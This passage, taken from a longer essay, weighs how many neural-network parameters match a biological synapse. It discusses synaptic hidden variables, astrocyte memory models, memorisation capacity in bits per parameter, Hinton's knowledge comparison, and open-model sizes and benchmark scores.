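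Training took only 1.5 to 2 times as long, though Kaplanis and colleagues achieved this by merging 64 updates of the chain into one. Carlsmith's very uncertain range for the extra computation is 2 to 30 times. Beyond these small tasks, in early tests on Atari games, larger networks with chains struggled to match ordinary ones. Another remedy for forgetting is to keep old examples and mix them with the new ones, although the store has to grow with the number of tasks.

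The ordinary networks in this experiment kept four numbers per parameter during training, against 33 in the network with chains. The four were the parameter itself, a second, slowly changing copy of it, and two running averages kept by Adam, a common optimiser (the procedure that decides how far to move each weight). Adam's averages fade exponentially, much faster than the traces in a chain, so they do less to protect old memories. Still, anyone who counts a synapse's hidden variables should count the optimiser's as well. A synapse with 12 variables has four times as many numbers as a weight that Adam is training, which has three. Once training ends, the network can run without the optimiser's numbers.

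### Neuromodulators

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline usually affect many synapses at once. In crabs and their relatives, a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach produces rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Different neuromodulators put this circuit into different states, as Adam Marblestone of Google DeepMind explained in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*. The circuit's wiring and synaptic strengths are therefore not enough to predict which rhythm it will produce.

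But a signal that many synapses share adds few numbers. If 100 chemicals matter and each of 10¹¹ neurons has its own level of each one, that makes 10¹³ numbers, a tenth of the number of synapses if there are 10¹⁴. These levels are also temporary, like the neurons' voltages. The total would be far larger if each synapse had its own learned *sensitivity* to each chemical, because k could then approach 100. But sensitivity depends on receptors, and cells of the same type probably have much the same ones.

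Dopamine can also control learning. In one type of rule, a synapse strengthens if both its neurons were active and dopamine was present within about the last three seconds. All the synapses can share the dopamine signal, but each needs its own temporary marker of recent activity. This marker adds one more number per synapse for learning, but again it doesn't store what the synapse has already learned.

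The crab circuit also gives a reason to doubt that every distinguishable synapse strength matters. Carlsmith cites a study that simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different synapse strengths could produce similar rhythms. But this circuit doesn't have to store a lifetime of facts, so synapses in the cortex may need more precision.

### Astrocytes

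A single astrocyte can touch over a million synapses with its fine branches. When a branch detects transmitter at a synapse, its calcium level rises, and it can release chemicals that alter the synapse. In *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025) propose that the connections between these branches store memories.

In their model, a process with calcium level pᵢⱼ surrounds the synapse between neurons i and j, and its level changes according to

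τ dpᵢⱼ/dt = −γpᵢⱼ + Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗ ψ(pₖₗ) + κ(sᵢⱼ) + dᵢⱼ

The calcium leaks away at rate γ, arrives from other processes, and responds to the state s of the synapse. ψ and κ are fixed functions, and d is a constant. T stores the memories. It sets how strongly each process affects the others, so a synapse can respond to distant neurons.

With N neurons, the model has about N² synapses and N² processes, and it can store about N³ patterns. That is about N memories per component, whereas an earlier design that Kozachkov and colleagues consider biologically plausible stores a constant number per component. The advantage comes from leaving the connections between processes, which are the N⁴ entries of T, out of the count. N³ patterns of N bits each contain N⁴ bits, so the network stores about one bit per parameter, just as an ordinary associative memory does, and it holds more because it has more parameters.

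The effect on k depends on how many separate numbers an astrocyte can store. One number for the whole cell would add about a millionth of a parameter per synapse. One learned number for each process would bring k to 2. If each process had r adjustable connections to other processes, k would be about 1 + r, and the network could store about rN patterns.

The full capacity requires every process to connect to every other, which for a million processes means a trillion separately adjustable connections. It is hard to see how calcium moving through one cell could provide them. If an astrocyte's branches form a simple tree, the tree has at most about two segments per tip, so even if the cell could tune each segment separately, it would add only about two numbers per synapse.

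Kozachkov and colleagues have tested the model only in simulation. One version stored 25 small images and retrieved the right one in all four examples they show. A second, trained by gradient descent, filled in images that had about 40% of their pixels masked. They propose blocking the movement of calcium inside real astrocytes, which should impair recall if they are right. But it might also impair recall if astrocytes merely help synapses to work, so that result would not show where memories are stored.

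Experiments show that astrocytes take part in memory. The review *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* describes work by Williamson and colleagues in which groups of astrocytes active during learning became active again during recall. In zebrafish, glia accumulate evidence that influences what the animal does next. Neither finding requires a separate number for each synapse. Bartol and colleagues found no relation between the size of a spine and whether an astrocyte touched or surrounded it.

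Astrocytes could also contribute to computation without storing anything. If every entry of T is set to 1, the astrocyte has no learned parameters, and the model approximates self-attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different words.

### How much computation slow processes need

Carlsmith expects most learning processes to add little computation, largely because they are slow or rare. The chemical cascades that some neuromodulators trigger take seconds or longer, and even gene responses that biologists call rapid take minutes. If each synapse receives one spike per second and each spike takes 1 FLOP, a process that happens once an hour at every synapse would have to take 3,600 FLOP each time to double the total.

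Some forms of plasticity respond to differences of a few milliseconds between spikes, so a computer may have to update hidden variables constantly even if the synapse's strength seldom changes. Marblestone also worried about neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules. Although they act slowly, the cortex has so many kinds that their interactions might still require a lot of computation. He saw no evidence that glia would change the estimates by orders of magnitude.

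Most of the learning rules that Carlsmith considered require little compute. A simple rule based on the activity of the two neurons takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and gradient descent roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network. He also cites an estimate that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy. If energy is a guide to computation, which it may not be, learning would at most double the computation needed for signalling.

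Two of the scientists he consulted gave reasons for more caution. Eve Marder, an expert on the crab circuit, pointed out that its biophysical mechanisms help it move smoothly between modes, and that most computational models can't reproduce these transitions. A simple model may match each rhythm but miss the transitions the animal needs. Marblestone was more optimistic because standard neuron models explain the circuit's fast computation well within any one state.

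Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may be optimising its ion channels as well as its synapses. The brain has far more channels than synapses, so if each channel were a separate learned parameter, the synapse count would greatly underestimate the number of parameters. A neuron is more likely to adjust the number of channels of each type in a stretch of membrane, as in branch-specific plasticity. The number of extra parameters would then depend on how short those stretches can be.

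## Can one artificial parameter do the work of many synapses?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a synapse does less than a weight, although dendrites, slow chemical variables and glia are reasons to think it does more. In *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he told CBS News that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do". He took this to suggest that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". If he is right, k is below 0.01 for storing facts.

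Hinton's figures are rough. He told Fortune (2023) that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any single person, while MIT Sloan reports him as saying a thousand times, and neither number was measured. He put the network behind ChatGPT at 500 billion to a trillion connections. The forum post *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* gives 1.8 trillion as the best public estimate for GPT-4. Doubling the model's size barely weakens his argument, though, because he starts from a hundredfold gap.

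Hinton has since changed the argument. In a later conversation with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that a person lives for only about two billion seconds and so has many connections but little experience, whereas a language model has trillions of examples and must fit what it learns into about a trillion connections. Backpropagation, the method that trains artificial networks, is very good at that. He repeated the point in StarTalk's *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton*, transcribed by Singju Post (2026), and said that brains and models are "solving slightly different problems". This is a weaker claim than the one from 2023, since a brain could be worse at packing knowledge into connections but better at learning from each experience.

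### Bits per parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used biographies of imaginary people to measure how many facts a model can hold. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program picked nearly every value at random from a fixed list, so the amount of information in each fact is known. A birth date, for example, was one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify. A whole biography comes to about 47 bits, not counting the name.

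Allen-Zhu and Li turned the biographies into sentences, trained language models of many sizes on them from scratch, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored. This was consistently about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Making seven-eighths of the training text junk cut the useful knowledge stored to a twentieth when each useful fact appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Nobody knows that much of Wikipedia, so Hinton is surely right about facts of this kind.

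Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no patterns at all. They trained small models, mostly of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One string therefore contains 64 × log₂ 2048 = 704 bits. A trained model gives each token a probability p, and encoding that token with the model's help takes −log₂ p bits. For N strings, the information the model has memorised is

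704N − (the sum of −log₂ p over all tokens)

The saving ranges from no bits, for a model that has learned nothing and gives every token a probability of 1/2048, to all the bits in the strings, for a model that has memorized them perfectly. As Morris and colleagues added strings, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They call this a lower bound because training may not find the best possible weights.

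The number of bits stored per parameter differs in other set-ups. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that models stored about 0.8 bits per parameter when memorising random labels. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), small networks stored 2.9 bits per parameter when memorising a random table.

### Comparing 3.6 bits with 4.7

A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits. If each synapse holds 4.7 bits, as estimated from the sizes of dendritic spines, the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 130 times as many. By those numbers, people should know far more than chatbots, so Hinton's observation looks like a paradox.

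But the 4.7 bits per synapse comes from counting distinguishable spine sizes, whereas the 3.6 bits per parameter is how much Morris and colleagues found a trained network could memorize. If we count the distinguishable values of a weight instead, a 16-bit weight holds 16 bits, and the brain's lead falls to a factor of about 30. Measuring synapses the way Morris and colleagues measured weights would require teaching a person random strings until they could remember no more.

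Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits, or 256 levels, without losing capacity. At 4 bits, or 16 levels, capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A synapse with 26 sizes is much closer to 16 levels than to 256. If synapses behaved like rounded weights, each would hold about one usable bit, and k for storage would be around 0.5. That is a big assumption, partly because a network that learned with coarse weights from the start might use them better than one whose weights were rounded after training. Still, limited precision alone falls far short of explaining a k of 0.01.

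### How much a person knows

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes tries to estimate how much information a brain has stored. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly holds the kind of information a language model also holds, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He puts this at 10¹⁰ bits, based on the size of language models. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives 10¹¹ bits, or about 10 gigabytes, which is 0.001 bits per synapse. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes.

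The estimate uses language models to gauge how much a person knows about language, so it can't be strong evidence about how people and language models compare. Byrnes also raised the estimate in 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. That is perhaps 3 gigabytes of text, and Peek remembered other things too. Byrnes now feels comfortable only with a limit of about 100 gigabytes, or 0.01 bits per synapse. At that limit, a parameter that stores 2 bits would still hold as much information as 200 synapses.

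Jacob Cannell, who has made his own forecasts from the brain's computing power, criticised a draft of the post. According to Byrnes, Cannell found it implausible that a language model stores 100 times as much linguistic information as an adult, because people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people are better mainly at working out how to do unfamiliar things, which may not require more stored information.

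### Why a synapse might do less

An artificial weight works every time, but many spikes release no transmitter when they reach a synapse. When there isn't time to average over many spikes, the brain has to average over many synapses instead. If each synapse works half the time, about 100 of them have to carry the same signal to bring the variation down to 10%. Byrnes quotes the commenter AI_WAIFU, who thinks brains need many extra connections partly because neurons fire noisily and sometimes die. Fewer duplicate synapses are needed where a neuron needs only a rough total of its thousands of inputs.

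A synapse may also get worse information about how to change. Backpropagation calculates for every weight at once whether raising or lowering it would reduce the network's error. Hinton told Mounk that nobody knows how the brain gets this information and none of the theories works really well. A synapse that has to rely on the activity of its own two cells and a shared signal like dopamine might often settle at a strength that contributes little. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* includes an extreme version of this handicap. When training changed only the numbers representing the input and output symbols and left all the other weights random, the network stored 0.4 bits per *trainable* parameter, a seventh of the usual amount. The brain's handicap is probably milder, especially if dendrites can carry error signals.

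Another difference is that brains can't copy weights from one place to another. A convolutional network learns to detect an edge once and applies the same weights all over the image. Byrnes points out that the primary visual cortex consists of perhaps hundreds of thousands of small columns, each of which sees a tiny part of the scene and has to learn about edges for itself. This is a clear case of many synapses holding little information, but by his figure visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and he has no equally clear explanation for the rest. He suggests more broadly that a synapse stores information and calculates with it in the same place, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. A language model partly avoids this by applying the same weights to every word of a text.

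Cannell's other objection was that compressing the brain's memory would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. Computer graphics has a similar trade-off. A small neural network can encode a three-dimensional scene, but it has to run all its weights to find the colour of one point. A large table of stored points takes more memory but needs only a few look-ups. Since the brain runs on 20 watts, it might well work more like the table, with many connections that are mostly silent.

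Byrnes doubts this because the brain doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He assumes that the cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that a tenth of this goes to language, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, which makes 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. He estimates that a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter the two passes take about 10¹² FLOP, a third as much as the brain. Byrnes also calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound. At 10¹³, the brain would use fewer FLOP than GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't show which is more efficient.

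Artificial networks offer better evidence on whether sparse activity wastes storage. A "mixture of experts" model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than ordinary ones, though they used just 8.8% of their parameters at a time. A network can therefore leave most of its parameters idle at any moment and lose little capacity. The brain's sparseness is much finer-grained, however, and may reduce capacity more.

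### Learning from less

All these storage figures come from networks trained on far more data than any person gets. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Someone who heard or read two words every second, day and night, for 20 years would encounter about 1.3 billion words, roughly a ten-thousandth as many. Children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, but they can remember a friend's birthday without hearing it 1,000 times.

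Spare capacity may make this possible. In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes suggests that the cortex holds a modest model of the world that the person believes, plus a vast number of tentative hypotheses, almost all false, which it tracks in case evidence for one builds up. This would explain why AI developers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. An adult's knowledge might then fit into a small fraction of the parameters needed to acquire it from one lifetime of experience, so k could be 0.01 for storage and close to 1 for learning from as little data as a person has. Developers can use fewer parameters where they have plenty of data, but not where examples are scarce.

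Byrnes reports an argument by Carl Shulman that the brain is much too large for the length of a human life. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters should train on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take over 30 million years at two tokens per second. Humans couldn't evolve to live that long, so evolution may have produced a big network with little training instead. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's memory is smaller than its synapse count suggests, and that its learning rules differ too much from a language model's for the same scaling rule to apply.

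Hinton's comparison also counts synapses that have nothing to do with the facts stored in a chatbot, such as those that move the body or keep it alive. If Byrnes is right that about a tenth of the cortex overlaps in function with a language model, the fair comparison is with roughly 10¹³ synapses, which outnumber a trillion parameters by ten to one instead of a hundred to one.

Recalling facts is only one ability, and reasoning depends on model size differently. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to obscure facts. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks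 halves about every three and a half months. Synapses don't change from year to year, so k for reasoning keeps falling as training methods improve, while k for facts has stayed about the same.

### Models of known size

However well the leading closed models perform, they can't settle this question, because their makers don't publish parameter counts. Li estimates their sizes from how many facts they know, so the estimates can't serve as independent evidence about knowledge per parameter. They could also be off by a factor of three in either direction.

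The best test among open models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 3% of 10¹⁴, according to the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. It is a mixture of experts that uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The total is the relevant count for knowledge, since Li found that it predicts factual recall better than the active count does.

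On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It did less well on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, coming first among open models but 13th overall. These results compare it with other models rather than with people. But for any task it does as well as a skilled person, 2.8 trillion parameters are evidently enough, so k for that task is at most about 0.03 if we compare the model with the whole brain, or 0.3 if we compare it with a tenth of the cortex.

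Models with the same number of parameters can also perform quite differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which also has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. After further reinforcement learning and some changes to the attention layers, the model's score on Agent Arena, which measures improvement over the average model, rose from 0.9% to 5.1%. A value of k taken from any one model is therefore an upper bound that better training may lower.

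The brain devotes many of its synapses to vision, which is not the main focus of either Terminal-Bench or Agent Arena. If the neocortex has 10¹⁴ synapses and they are spread evenly, visual cortex has about 1.8 × 10¹³, more than six times the number of parameters in Kimi K3.1 Pro. But many of those synapses probably store the same thing, since each cortical column has to learn about edges separately. A model that shares its weights across an image might therefore need far fewer parameters to see as well as a person.
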